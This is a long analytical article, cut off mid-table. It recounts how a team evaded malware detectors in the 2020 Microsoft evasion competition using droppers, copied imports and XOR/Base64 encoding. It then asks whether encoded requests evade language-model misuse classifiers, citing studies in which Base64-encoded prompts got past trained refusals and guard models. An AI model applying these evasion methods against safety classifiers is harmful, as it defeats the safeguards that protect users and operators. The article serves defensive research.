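# Encoding-based evasion in the 2020 malware-detector competition, and whether misuse classifiers for language models share the weakness

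## How malware detectors and misuse classifiers reach a verdict

A malware detector is software that classifies programs as harmful or harmless. A misuse classifier does a similar job for a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It flags requests for dangerous help and answers that provide it. Developers now build many filters of both kinds with machine learning. They label examples as harmful or harmless, then train a model that gives a new item a higher score the more it resembles the harmful examples.

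Malware detectors and misuse classifiers both face people who try to evade them. In Microsoft's 2020 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, entrants tried to get 50 pieces of Windows malware past three machine-learning detectors without breaking the malware. One team succeeded with all 50 by wrapping, padding and encoding them. Language models can read and write some of the same encodings, so these methods might also work against the misuse classifiers used with them. They might also fail, because a misuse classifier reaches its verdict rather differently.

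### What a static detector measures

Windows programs use a file format called Portable Executable, or PE. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) describes its layout. Headers at the front of the file record details such as the type of machine the program needs, the number of sections and the address where execution starts. A section table then gives the name, position and size of each section. There is usually one section for code, one or more for data, and often one for resources such as icons and fonts. An import table lists the operating-system functions that the program declares it may call, so it gives a rough guide to what the program can do.

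Two other regions matter for evasion. Sections have to start at regular intervals, so the file often contains padding between them, called slack space. The file can also hold extra material at its end, called the overlay. Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, who built one of the detectors in the competition, point out in *Against All Odds* (2020) that an attacker can fill either region without changing how the program runs.

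Static analysis means judging a file from its contents without running it. EMBER shows how that works in practice. It is a public dataset of measurements from 1.1 million PE files, together with a simple detector that later researchers have often built on. The measurements, or features, fall into eight groups. Five require software that understands the PE format:

- general information, such as file size and the number of imported functions
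- header fields, including the timestamp and the version of the tool that linked the program
- imported functions, by library and name
- exported functions, which the file offers to other programs
- the name, size and other properties of each section

The remaining three treat the file as a sequence of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. One counts how often each byte value occurs. Another slides a window along the file and records which byte values occur in orderly stretches and which in disorderly ones. The last finds runs of at least five printable characters and records their number, their average length, and how many look like web addresses or file paths. It also counts occurrences of the letters "MZ", which mark the start of a Windows program and are therefore weak evidence that the file contains a second program.

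A learned model needs a list of fixed length, but the number of possible library and function names has no natural limit. Anderson and Roth therefore use a hash function, a fixed rule that assigns each name to one of a set number of slots (1,024 for imported functions). Different names sometimes land in the same slot, which loses a little precision. Every program, whatever its size, then becomes a list of 2,351 numbers.

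The detector turns the list into a score using 100 small decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on individual features, and each path through it ends in a positive or negative number. The detector adds up the numbers from all the trees and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. This procedure doesn't track what the program does, so a function in the import table counts the same whether the program calls it a thousand times or never.

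A detector can also learn its own features instead of using hand-picked ones. Anderson and Roth also trained MalConv, a neural network that learns features from a file's raw bytes. It did slightly worse than the trees despite having about a hundred times as many adjustable parameters. MalConv is still a static detector, so if the bytes stored in the file are an encoded version of something else, it receives only the encoded version.

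Training examples also strongly affect what a static detector learns. The Adobe Malware Classifier, an older tool, used only seven features, and its harmless training examples were largely files from Windows itself. Critics suspected that it had learned to separate Windows files from everything else rather than malware from harmless software. When Anderson and Roth ran it on their own test files, it wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless ones. This result fits the critics' suspicion, but Anderson and Roth could not tell whether the training data was biased or merely outdated.

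Dynamic analysis runs the program in isolation and observes what it does, such as the order in which it calls on the operating system. Encoding the file offers much less protection against this method, since a program has to decode its instructions before it can carry them out. But dynamic analysis takes time, and Quiring and colleagues left it out of their detector because the competition allowed only five seconds per file. Anderson and Roth also note that some malware checks for debuggers and similar tools before doing anything else. Static analysis, by contrast, can stop a harmful program before it runs.

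### Thresholds and errors

A score becomes a verdict only when someone picks a decision threshold, the score at or above which the filter flags an item. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that the filter wrongly flags. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful items that it misses. Suppose a filter scores 1,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones:

| Threshold | Harmless requests flagged | FPR | Harmful requests missed | FNR |
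| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 20 of 1,000 | 2% | 5 of 100 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 1 of 1,000 | 0.1% | 30 of 100 | 30% |

Both rows use the same filter. Raising the threshold spares 19 harmless users but lets through 25 more harmful requests. So an FNR, or a claim that an attack "beats" a filter, means little without the corresponding FPR.

Even the stricter setting can produce mostly false alarms, because harmful requests are rare. If a service receives a million harmless requests a day and 100 harmful ones, a classifier that catches 70 of the harmful ones at an FPR of 0.1% also raises 1,000 false alarms. This is why operators want very low FPRs. For the EMBER detector, a threshold of 0.871 keeps the FPR under 0.1% and catches about 93% of the malware in the test set. Allowing an FPR of just under 1% lets it catch over 98%.

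Those catch rates are for ordinary malware. Anderson and Roth call their dataset relatively easy because they counted a file as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products had flagged it. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the dataset with 3.2 million newer files and a longer feature list of 2,568 numbers, which now covers digital signatures and the errors that a damaged or altered file causes when software tries to parse it. Its baseline detector catches 94.48% of malware at a 1% FPR.

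They also set aside 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product had missed at first. On a combined measure of precision and catch rate, with a maximum of 1, the detector scored 0.997 on the ordinary test set and 0.572 when these evasive files replaced the ordinary malware. Part of the drop came from having few evasive files relative to harmless ones, which gives false alarms more weight. But that can't explain all of it, because the detector scored 0.899 with an even smaller group of malware, 2,709 files from families that were absent from the training data.

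An attacker's chance of evading a filter also depends on how much they can learn about it. With black-box access, the attacker can submit items and see the verdicts but cannot inspect the filter. The competition gave attackers this kind of access, returning only a yes or no for each file. Quiring and colleagues observe that an attacker can reduce this handicap by training a substitute detector on public data such as EMBER, working out an evasion against it in private, and using the real filter only to check the result.

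### Classifiers around a language model

A misuse classifier takes text as input. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. The classifier is typically a language model itself, often smaller than the one it guards, that developers have trained further for this task. It processes the tokens in order, so each token affects how the network represents later ones, and then outputs a score for the whole text.

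Unlike a table of byte counts, a misuse classifier can use context. This helps a good deal, but individual words can still affect its verdict. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?", which only a filter that goes by vocabulary should flag. The paper's guard model still flagged 4% of the requests in XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests with alarming wording.

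The classifiers also differ in which part of a conversation they receive. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes an input classifier that receives only the user's request, before the guarded model has answered, and an output classifier that receives only the answer. A language model generates the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content.

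The output classifier has the harder job, because chatbots display an answer while they are still producing it. Waiting for the end would spoil the product, and blocking afterwards would come too late. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the classifier to estimate, after every token, the probability

p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ)

where t₁ to tₖ are the tokens so far and y = 1 means that the complete answer will be harmful. As soon as the estimate passes the threshold, the system stops the answer. Whatever the user has already received stays received, so a slow classifier leaks.

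A harmful answer can look innocent on its own. If a user and a model have agreed on code words earlier in the conversation, a classifier that receives only the answer cannot interpret them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposed an exchange classifier for this reason. It first scores the request alone and then scores the answer, in batches of tokens, together with the request. The researchers used their input classifier for this new role without special training, giving it the rest of the conversation as well. This took about 50% more computation than the earlier pair of classifiers, because a larger model checked every answer.

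Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a cascade that reduces the computation needed for screening. A lightweight classifier screens all traffic, and a stronger one examines only what the first flags, roughly a tenth of the total. The first stage can have a high false-alarm rate because a flag there leads to a second check rather than a refusal. In the final version, the first stage is an activation probe, a small classifier that uses the guarded model's internal values instead of its text.

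OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. Fast classifiers check whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity at all, then a slower reasoning model compares the answer with a detailed list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Many publicly available guard models are simpler. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, evaluates guard models that take a request or an answer and return a label in words, such as "safe" or "unsafe".

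The threshold matters as much for misuse classifiers as it does for malware detectors. Sharma and colleagues' first prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one prompting strategy that gets a guarded model to answer nearly all forbidden questions in a domain. But it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, too many for any company to accept. For the improved version, they tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within fixed FPR limits on public collections of harmless requests. That version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

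### Trained refusals are a different safeguard

A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request with no classifier involved, because developers reward the model during training for refusing such requests. Users can easily confuse a trained refusal with a classifier's block, since both deny them what they asked for, but either safeguard can fail while the other still works.

Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of each safeguard by running a sample of prompts against several configurations of the system. The prompts came from their red-teaming programme, in which outsiders tried to break the system for money. A model without any refusal training gave a usefully harmful answer to about 16% of the prompts. Refusal training reduced that only to about 14%. Adding the input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was probably low because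 the attackers had altered their questions so much to get past the safeguards that many prompts no longer asked for anything harmful enough to count.

A second test avoided that problem by discarding prompts that failed even against a model without refusal training. Of the remaining attacks, 86% succeeded against the model with refusal training alone, and fewer than 5% succeeded against the same model with classifiers.

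Those figures are for 2024 models, and refusals have become much more robust since. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. It lists refusals and classifiers as separate layers, and the system card states that its jailbreak tests cover the model with the production classifiers switched off. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI also trains the refusals separately from the classifiers, so that an input that defeats one is less likely to defeat the other.

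When a model in an experiment answers an encoded request with no classifier running, its trained refusals have failed. The experiment doesn't establish whether a classifier would have flagged the request, because a classifier has different training data, a different task and its own threshold. A classifier's failure to flag an encoded request also does no harm if the model behind it refuses or can't make sense of the encoding.

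*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique that falls between the two safeguards. Right after responding, Anthropic's Claude models assess each conversation, prompted by a short extra instruction. The guarded model serves as its own classifier, so it can use whatever it understood while answering. At a 1% false-positive rate, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful. Because the comparison is with another classifier, the figure does not account for harmful conversations that both missed.

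### One word, two encodings

The winning team's encodings are old and simple, and the word "cat" is enough to illustrate them. A computer stores "cat" as three bytes with the values 99, 97 and 116.

XOR encoding combines each byte with a key, flipping the bits where the key has a 1 and leaving the others unchanged. The one-byte key 7, which is 00000111 in binary, flips the last three bits of every byte. If the word "cat" is encoded with this key, the letter c (01100011) becomes d (01100100), and the whole word becomes "dfs". Applying the same key again restores "cat".

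Base64 is a standard way of writing arbitrary data with 64 printable characters, and is common in e-mail attachments. It needs no key. It encodes "cat" as "Y2F0" by regrouping the word's 24 bits from three sets of eight into four sets of six, then writing each set of six as one of the 64 characters.

To see what each encoding does to a detector's byte statistics, it helps to have a measure of disorder. Entropy, in bits per byte, is

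H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of bytes that have the value i, and the sum runs over the values that occur. A file that repeats a single byte has an entropy of 0. A file in which all 256 values are equally common has the maximum, 8.

| Form | Text | Byte values | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | cat | 99, 97, 116 | 1.58 |
| XOR, key 7 | dfs | 100, 102, 115 | 1.58 |
| Base64 | Y2F0 | 89, 50, 70, 48 | 2.00 |

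XOR with a one-byte key maps each byte value to a different, unique value. This rearranges the counts in the byte histogram without changing them, so the entropy stays the same. A detector that looks only for unusually high entropy therefore cannot detect the encoding. The readable strings do change, and any web address or file path among them disappears.

Base64, by contrast, replaces every three bytes with four characters, so the data grows by a third. Each character is one of 64, so it can carry at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Entropy per byte tends to rise for a short word or ordinary prose, as it does for "cat". It falls for dense data. A code section in one of Anderson and Roth's sample records has an entropy of 6.37, which Base64 would reduce to 6 or below. The output also consists entirely of printable characters, so a detector that summarises strings registers the encoded program as one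 very long string.

Base64 and single-byte XOR offer little secrecy, since anyone can reverse Base64 and a one-byte XOR key has only 255 useful values to try. An attacker can use them to evade a filter only if the filter does not decode the content and something after it does. In a malware attack, the program itself does the decoding when it runs, and with a chatbot, the language model would do it.

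Quiring and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the mismatch between the features that a detector extracts and the part of the file that the computer processes. They had slack space and overlays in mind, but the idea also applies to any system in which one component checks an input and another uses it, because the two may work from different forms of that input.

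## What happened in the 2020 competition

The competition followed a similar contest in 2019, described in Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*. Contestants that year had white-box access, meaning they could inspect the code and learned parameters of the three detectors they attacked. Two were versions of MalConv, and the third was Ember, the decision-tree detector that came with the EMBER dataset. The organisers warned that none of them was ready for real use, and both MalConv versions wrongly flagged more than half of harmless files. A team from the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil got all 50 malware samples past all three detectors, but another contestant did so first. The team returned in 2020 with the same tools and won.

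### The rules

The 2020 organisers added a contest for people who build detectors and stopped attackers from inspecting the detectors' internals. The defender challenge ran from 15 June to 23 July and the attacker challenge from 6 August to 18 September, according to Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020).

Defenders could use any design and any training data. To qualify, a detector had to meet three conditions on test files that its designers had never had access to:

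- an FPR below 1%
- an FNR below 10%
- a verdict within five seconds for every file

About 60 people registered for the competition, according to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020), an account by one of the organisers. The organisers received only two valid detectors and added Ember as a third. The winner would be the defender whose detector attackers evaded least often.

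Attackers received 50 real Windows malware samples from 30 families, including some that give a remote criminal full control of a computer. All three detectors flagged every sample in its original form. An attacker earned one point for each detector that a modified sample evaded, so the maximum was 150. Modified files could be no larger than about 2 megabytes.

A modified file earned points only if it still worked. The organisers ran it in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a program does, and checked that it left the same traces as the original. Changing a few bytes of a program can easily stop it from running, whereas an image with a few changed pixels can still be recognisable. So it makes sense for malware authors to add material around a program or wrap the whole program, which leaves the working parts unchanged.

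Attackers had only black-box access to the detectors. If two attackers tied on points, the one who had submitted fewer queries won. CUJO AI noticed that this rule made attackers slower and more cautious about submitting files.

Attackers knew more about some detectors than others, though. Everyone could download Ember and test files against it in private. The Paraná team, the eventual winner, had also entered a detector of its own, so it knew exactly how two of its three targets worked. The third, entered by a team at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, was a black box to it.

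### What each detector measured

Ember used all eight groups of EMBER features, from headers and imports to byte counts and printable strings.

The Paraná team called its detector needforspeed. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2020) explain in *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* that they picked the EMBER features they thought attackers would find hardest to manipulate. They kept about two dozen numbers, such as the timestamp, code size and number of sections, along with counts of a few telltale strings, including web addresses and the "MZ" marker. They also kept several lists of names, chiefly those of the libraries and functions that the file imports. They dropped the general byte counts and entropy measures.

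To turn those lists into numbers, they borrowed a method from text search. TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", gives a word more weight if it occurs often in a document and less weight if it occurs in many documents. The textbook formula is

w(t, d) = tf(t, d) × ln(N / df(t))

where tf(t, d) is how often word t occurs in document d, N is the number of documents, and df(t) is the number of documents that contain t. In needforspeed, each file's import list is a document and each function name is a word. Suppose that there are 1,000 files. A function that 900 of them import gets a weight of ln(1,000/900), or about 0.1. A function that only 10 import gets ln(1,000/10), or about 4.6. The rare function distinguishes files from one another much better, so this is a sensible scheme for sorting ordinary software.

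Two details make it easier to attack. The team kept only the 300 most frequent words of each kind, so a function outside that group has no weight. The standard software they used also rescales each file's weights so that their squares add up to 1. If a file has four imports of equal weight, each ends up at 0.5, and adding twelve more like them lowers each to 0.25. An attacker can therefore keep a suspicious import and weaken its signal by declaring many others.

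A random forest then classified each file by averaging the predictions of 100 decision trees, each trained on a different random part of the training data. The team first trained the forest on Brazilian malware, but it did badly on samples from the 2019 contest. They then retrained it on 1.6 million labelled files from EMBER.

They also changed the threshold so that the final version accepted a file as harmless only if the forest gave it more than an 80% probability of being harmless. Ceschin and colleagues report that this cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to under 0.1%. They do not explain this result, which is puzzling because demanding more certainty before letting a file through should cause more false alarms. In any case, needforspeed met the organisers' limit of 1%.

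Before the attacks began, needforspeed detected 88.91% of 594 evasive files from the 2019 contest, all of them variants of that year's 50 samples. This made it look fairly robust, but the files used 2019 evasion techniques, and the result was a poor predictor of what a new attack would do.

The Braunschweig team's detector was PEberus, which some accounts call by its scoreboard name, "domumpqb". Quiring and colleagues built it on the principle that several different defences are harder to evade than one. It applied several classification models, so a change that fooled one might not fool another. It also checked slack space and the overlay for suspicious content, so padding a file with material from harmless software could count against the file. Finally, PEberus tracked the queries it received.

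### The winning team's attempts

The Paraná team started with the method that had worked in 2019, appending random bytes and strings from harmless programs to the original samples. This earned 44 points, with 36 samples getting past Ember, eight past needforspeed and none past PEberus.

Those numbers fit the detectors' designs quite well. Appending material to a file changes the byte counts and string summaries that Ember used. The designers of needforspeed had dropped most of those features, and PEberus was built to look for this kind of padding.

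The next technique was a dropper, a program that carried the original malware as a resource, wrote it to disk and launched it. All 50 samples now evaded Ember, because the headers, imports and code that Ember measured belonged mostly to the dropper, and the malware was a block of data inside it. Droppers had beaten every detector in 2019, but in 2020 needforspeed and PEberus still flagged many of them.

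The team turned to needforspeed, since they knew it best. They suspected that it was flagging the dropper because of one import, a Windows function for locating resources, which droppers use far more often than harmless programs do. They first tried to hide the import with a packer. Packers compress or encrypt a program and add code that restores it at run time, so a packed file declares few imports. Each of the three packers they tried raised the detector's confidence that the file was malware. Ceschin and colleagues conclude that classifiers tend to learn packing as a sign of malware, whatever the packed file contains.

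So they added imports instead. They looked for a harmless program that used the same suspicious function and found the Windows Calculator, which needforspeed rated as harmless with 100% confidence. They then gave the dropper the Calculator's imports by mentioning the functions in dead code. The dropper never called them, but they still appeared in its import table, and the detector counted them in full. All 50 samples evaded detection. They had to copy all the imports, because a partial match could leave a combination of libraries and functions that the detector still recognised.

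That left PEberus, which the dropper already evaded with 21 of the 50 samples. Since the droppers were nearly identical apart from the malware inside, the team reasoned that PEberus must be detecting something in the contents of the other 29. They encoded the embedded malware and had the dropper decode it at runtime.

SECRET (2020), an earlier account from the team's research group, describes this last step in more detail. XOR with a one-byte key got most of the remaining samples through, and Base64 got the final few through. The team later found that different XOR keys worked for those too, so Base64 was convenient but not necessary.

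| Version of the malware | Past Ember | Past needforspeed | Past PEberus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strings and random bytes appended | 36 | 8 | 0 |
| Dropper with the Calculator's imports | 50 | 50 | 21 |
| The same dropper with encoded contents | 50 | 50 | 50 |

By this account, the team earned 121 of its 150 points without encoding anything. The other 29 came from samples that needed encoding to evade one detector, and this method relied on the dropper to decode them.

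The team's order of events is probably more accurate than CUJO AI's, which puts XOR first, then the dead imports, then a switch to Base64. The team's two accounts agree with each other, and the team knew what it had tried on its own computers before submitting anything. If CUJO AI's order were right, it would be harder to say how much the dropper and the imports had achieved by themselves.

### Why packing failed and encoding worked

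Packing and encoding both hide a program's contents, but packing made needforspeed more likely to flag files, while encoding helped malware evade PEberus. The comparison is imperfect because the detectors were different. Still, packers are common in malware and leave recognisable marks on the whole file, including an unusually short import list. The team's dropper had a long, ordinary import list and kept its encoded data where programs usually keep data.

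The encoded data usually did not stand out by its entropy. Ceschin and colleagues compared the highest-entropy section of each original sample with that of its droppers, and in most cases found the same value. Packing, compression and embedding often raise entropy, but many of the originals were already highly disordered, which left little room for an increase. Some Base64 versions had lower entropy than the malware they contained, as expected from Base64's limit of 6 bits per character.

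A detector would therefore have gained little against these droppers by flagging high-entropy files. CUJO AI expected malware authors to go further and encode their programs to resemble ordinary prose.

### The attackers' explanations

The winning team's conclusions about what each detector measured have circulated along with the result. These conclusions are partly guesses and don't always match what the detectors' designers wrote.

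Ember uses byte counts and string summaries as well as PE headers, according to Anderson and Roth's list of features. That list explains the success of appending strings and random bytes to the end of a file, which worked on 36 of 50 samples, much better than Ceschin and colleagues' description of Ember as a detector that works from PE headers. Appending leaves the headers unchanged, so it would have achieved almost nothing if Ember had relied on them alone.

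The runner-up in the attacker challenge evaded needforspeed, the detector SECRET built, a few times by adding digital signatures to malware. This surprised SECRET, which believed that needforspeed did not use signature data and suggested that strings in the signatures were responsible. But SECRET's own list of features includes whether a file has a signature, so either the strings or that feature could have caused the evasions.

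The team concluded that PEberus checked strings in the embedded malware. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, that PEberus detected 29 samples because of something about their unencoded contents. XOR removes readable strings, but it also removes the "MZ" marker and changes every other recognisable byte sequence. Any of these might have mattered to one of PEberus's several models. Entropy is a less likely explanation, since XOR with a one-byte key leaves it unchanged and still allowed most of the 29 to evade detection.

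The checks on slack space and overlays could not be expected to help against the dropper. Quiring and colleagues had designed them for material that plays no part in running a program, but the dropper kept the encoded malware in a resource, a legitimate part of a Windows program that it actually used. To find the malware by static analysis, a detector would have to extract the resource's contents and decode them. SECRET argued that the five-second time limit made even extraction impractical, and suggested that future contests have separate categories for fast and thorough detectors.

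### The scores

The Paraná team uploaded its final files on 6 September and reached the maximum score. It led until the last hours, when Ryan Reeves overtook it by using fewer queries. The organisers congratulated Reeves as the winner and asked for a description of his method, as the rules required. While reading it, CUJO AI's organiser realised that something was wrong. A repair to the scoring system had introduced a bug that made it accept every file as working, including files that crashed, for the last five days of the competition.

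The correction put the Paraná team back in first place. It also changed the total of the runner-up, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red. In the post *Participating in the Microsoft Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition*, the researcher recalls having about 48 points early on and reaching a total of 84 points from 378 queries after a last-minute push. Ceschin and colleagues' table of final results lists only 47 points for the runner-up.

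| Entrant | Points | Queries | Queries per point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraná team | 150 | 741 | 4.94 |
| Second | 47 | 162 | 3.45 |
| Third | 44 | 150 | 3.41 |
| Fourth | 1 | 78 | 78 |

The bug gives some idea of how much the requirement for working malware limited the attackers. Without that requirement, one entrant appeared to match the maximum score, and another nearly doubled a total that had not changed for weeks.

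Ceschin and colleagues' figure of 4.94 queries is an average per point, not per sample as they present it. Each sample could earn three points, so the team used nearly 15 queries per sample, which is still few. But this count excludes the team's private tests, which were a large part of its method. The team had built the known detectors into its own sandbox and tried files there first. An attacker facing three unfamiliar detectors would probably need many more queries.

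The runner-up forged a digital signature in Microsoft's name and filled it with long runs of reassuring words. In one example, adding this signature alone cut Ember's score from 0.9999 to 0.30. The malware itself was unchanged, though the file nearly doubled in size. The method used no encoding, which is further evidence that Ember had more basic weaknesses.

PEberus won the defender challenge. Quiring and colleagues report these evasion rates across the competition, and SECRET gives the corresponding counts:

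| Detector | Evasion rate | Evasions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PEberus | 23% | 65 |
| needforspeed | 58% | 165 |
| Ember | 94% | 270 |

Dividing the counts by the rates gives roughly 285 files for each detector. The counts add up to 500, about twice the combined points of all the entrants in the final table, so they must include something besides final points, perhaps repeated successes with the same sample or files that the organisers later disqualified.

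The clear ranking of the three detectors is good evidence that PEberus's mixture of defences made evasion harder for most attackers. But the rates are averages over the entrants' submissions, and SECRET itself doubted how representative they were, because they depend on the attackers' skill. The best attacker evaded all three detectors with all 50 samples.

False positives also complicate the comparison. After the competition, SECRET complained that the detectors had labelled most of the harmless files it took from the Windows system folder as malware. The group gave no counts and did not say which detectors were worst. All the qualifying detectors had false-positive rates below 1% on the organisers' test, so the Windows files may have differed from the harmless files in that test. If the complaint is right, some of the detectors' resistance to evasion came from labelling too many files as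 malware. SECRET wanted future contests to measure false positives at every stage.

CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that in the following year's competition, attackers evaded the best detectors in less than 0.2% of almost 90,000 submissions, down from 23%. The detectors may have improved less than this drop suggests, because many of the files were presumably repeated attempts with the same malware. More than 120 contestants registered, so each made up to 750 submissions on average. An attacker who succeeds once after hundreds of failures has a very low evasion rate but still ends up with a working file.

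### The check on commercial scanners

The three detectors were research systems or contest entries, so it is natural to ask whether the same files would evade products that people buy. CUJO AI made a small test with VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with dozens of antivirus engines. It uploaded the first ten samples from the competition in several forms:

| Form of the malware | Average share of engines that flagged it |
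| --- | --- |
| Original | 79% |
| Winning team's version | 62% |
| Original with sections of meaningless data added | 65% |
| Original in a self-extracting archive | 53% |

The winning version reduced detection by 17 percentage points, far short of the complete evasion that the team achieved in the competition. Encoding may explain little of this reduction, because adding meaningless data lowered detection almost as much, and an ordinary self-extracting archive, which many people use to send documents, lowered it more.

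Ten samples are too few for precise estimates. CUJO AI also warned that comparisons based on VirusTotal have well-known limitations. VirusTotal shows how engines classify a stored file, while an installed antivirus product may also monitor what the program does when it runs. Results also varied by engine, and some engines flagged the winning version of a file after missing the original.

Ceschin and colleagues checked all 50 samples themselves and also found lower detection. They looked more closely at five products whose makers advertise machine learning, all of which had flagged the originals. Three of the five missed the new version of the sample whose overall detection rate changed least, and four missed the new version of the sample whose rate changed most.

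The original 50 samples belonged to 30 malware families. After the team's changes, the engines assigned them to only 19 families and labelled 20 of them "razy", a family that steals cryptocurrency. The team thinks this happened because razy often arrives in a dropper. If so, many engines that still flagged the files had detected a suspicious wrapper without identifying the malware inside it.

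## The case that misuse classifiers share the weakness

The last 29 malware samples got past PEberus because it examined encoded bytes that only the dropper would decode. Similarly, a language model can sit behind a filter that uses fairly little compute and examines the text as written, while the more capable system behind the filter interprets what the text means. If that system can interpret a form of writing that the filter can't, an attacker can use it to evade the filter.

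### Who does the decoding

Windows can't run an encoded program, so encoded malware has to include its own decoder. This gives a detector something to find, such as the import that apparently led needforspeed to flag many droppers. An encoded request to a chatbot doesn't need a decoder, because large models learn common encodings from their training text. In this respect, the attacker has an easier job with a chatbot than with Windows.

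The attacker must get the answer through as well as the request. If the model answers in plain text, an output classifier can read the answer however the request was written. The attacker can avoid this by asking for an encoded answer and decoding it out of reach of any filter.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) turns this point into a proof about filters that examine answers. It starts from the rule that if a text x is forbidden and g is a reversible encoding, then g(x) should also be forbidden for any user who can reverse g, because that user can recover x. Now suppose a filter permits text A and forbids text B. A user and a model could agree on a code in which A stands for B. The filter receives the same text whether the model means A or B, so under the rule it must block A too. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text, so a filter that follows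 the rule strictly has to block everything or nothing.

This proof makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the model can apply any encoding a user describes. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the models of the time made too many mistakes for this, though a model with a code interpreter might manage it. The second is that the filter knows nothing about the encoding, but an exchange classifier would often see the instructions for it in the user's request. So the proof rules out a perfect output filter but doesn't show how often an imperfect one would fail.

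Glukhov and colleagues make a separate argument about requests that contain programs. To judge such a request, a filter may need to work out what the program would do, and Rice's theorem establishes that no general procedure can do this for every program. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they cite malware detection as a field where the problem is still hard in practice. They recommend borrowing methods from computer security, such as monitoring users and controlling access, instead of relying on a better classifier.

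### Mismatched generalization

Much of the later work on encoded requests draws on *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two reasons why a model with safety training still gives harmful answers. One is competing objectives, where the model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. The other is mismatched generalization, where the model has an ability that its safety training never covered.

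Base64 is their main example of mismatched generalization. A large model first learns from a huge, varied body of text, which probably includes enough Base64 for it to learn to follow encoded instructions. Safety training uses far fewer and less varied examples. If few or none of them are in Base64, the model never learns to refuse harmful requests written that way.

Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful requests, which they took or adapted from the developers' own safety tests. In the Base64 test, they encoded the request and asked for an encoded answer:

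| Model | Answered plain request | Answered in Base64 test | Refused in Base64 test | Unclear reply in Base64 test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 3% | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | 0% | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 3% | 6% | 91% |

The attack failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least capable of the three models, because it couldn't decode the requests. The other two could, and they answered about a third. Encoding only the request worked on just 9% of requests for GPT-4 and none for Claude, so the form of the answer mattered too. Combining Base64 with other tricks raised the success rate to as much as 94% for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude, but those tricks also exploited competing objectives, so encoding alone doesn't explain these rates.

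These are models from 2023, and current ones refuse far more reliably. The results also concern trained refusals alone. In the original account, one network has both the ability to read Base64 and the incomplete safety training. The explanation carries over to a separate classifier only if several more things are true:

- The guarded model understands the encoded request and its own refusals fail.
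- The classifier can't decode the request, or can decode it but hasn't learned to flag harmful content in that form.
- The classifier doesn't flag the text simply for looking encoded.
- The answer gets past any output classifier as well.

Wei and colleagues extended their argument to filters. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They argued that a filter built on a less capable model isn't robust, because a model that can't decode Base64 can't flag a Base64 request. The argument is plausible, but they tested no filters. It also doesn't cover classifiers that can decode a request but could still fail for the reason they gave for GPT-4.

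Researchers have continued to study the idea mostly through models' behaviour. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests it by combining attack techniques that a model can resist one at a time. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues had 48 students attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, and sorted the 1,364 conversations into seven families of technique. Their results give a reason for caution, because encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate, 9.4%, barely above the 6.4% for students who used no technique.

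That result may not apply to stronger models. Minerva may have failed to understand the encoded requests, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, though Giarrusso and colleagues don't report whether this happened. Their category also includes misspellings and paraphrases, and only 13 of its 139 conversations succeeded. Still, disguising a request can make the attack itself fail.

### Tests of separate guards

Evidence on separate classifiers came later, and it is strong for some publicly available guards. In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter guard model, on 1,879 harmful requests. It flagged 81.64% of them in plain form. They then disguised the same requests in ten ways, including Base64, a Caesar cipher (which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places) and translation into Zulu.

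They also built an improved version with two changes. It decoded or translated such requests before classification, and it had further training on examples of the attacks. The table gives the share of requests that each version flagged:

| Form of the request | Llama Guard 3 | Improved version |
| --- | --- | --- |
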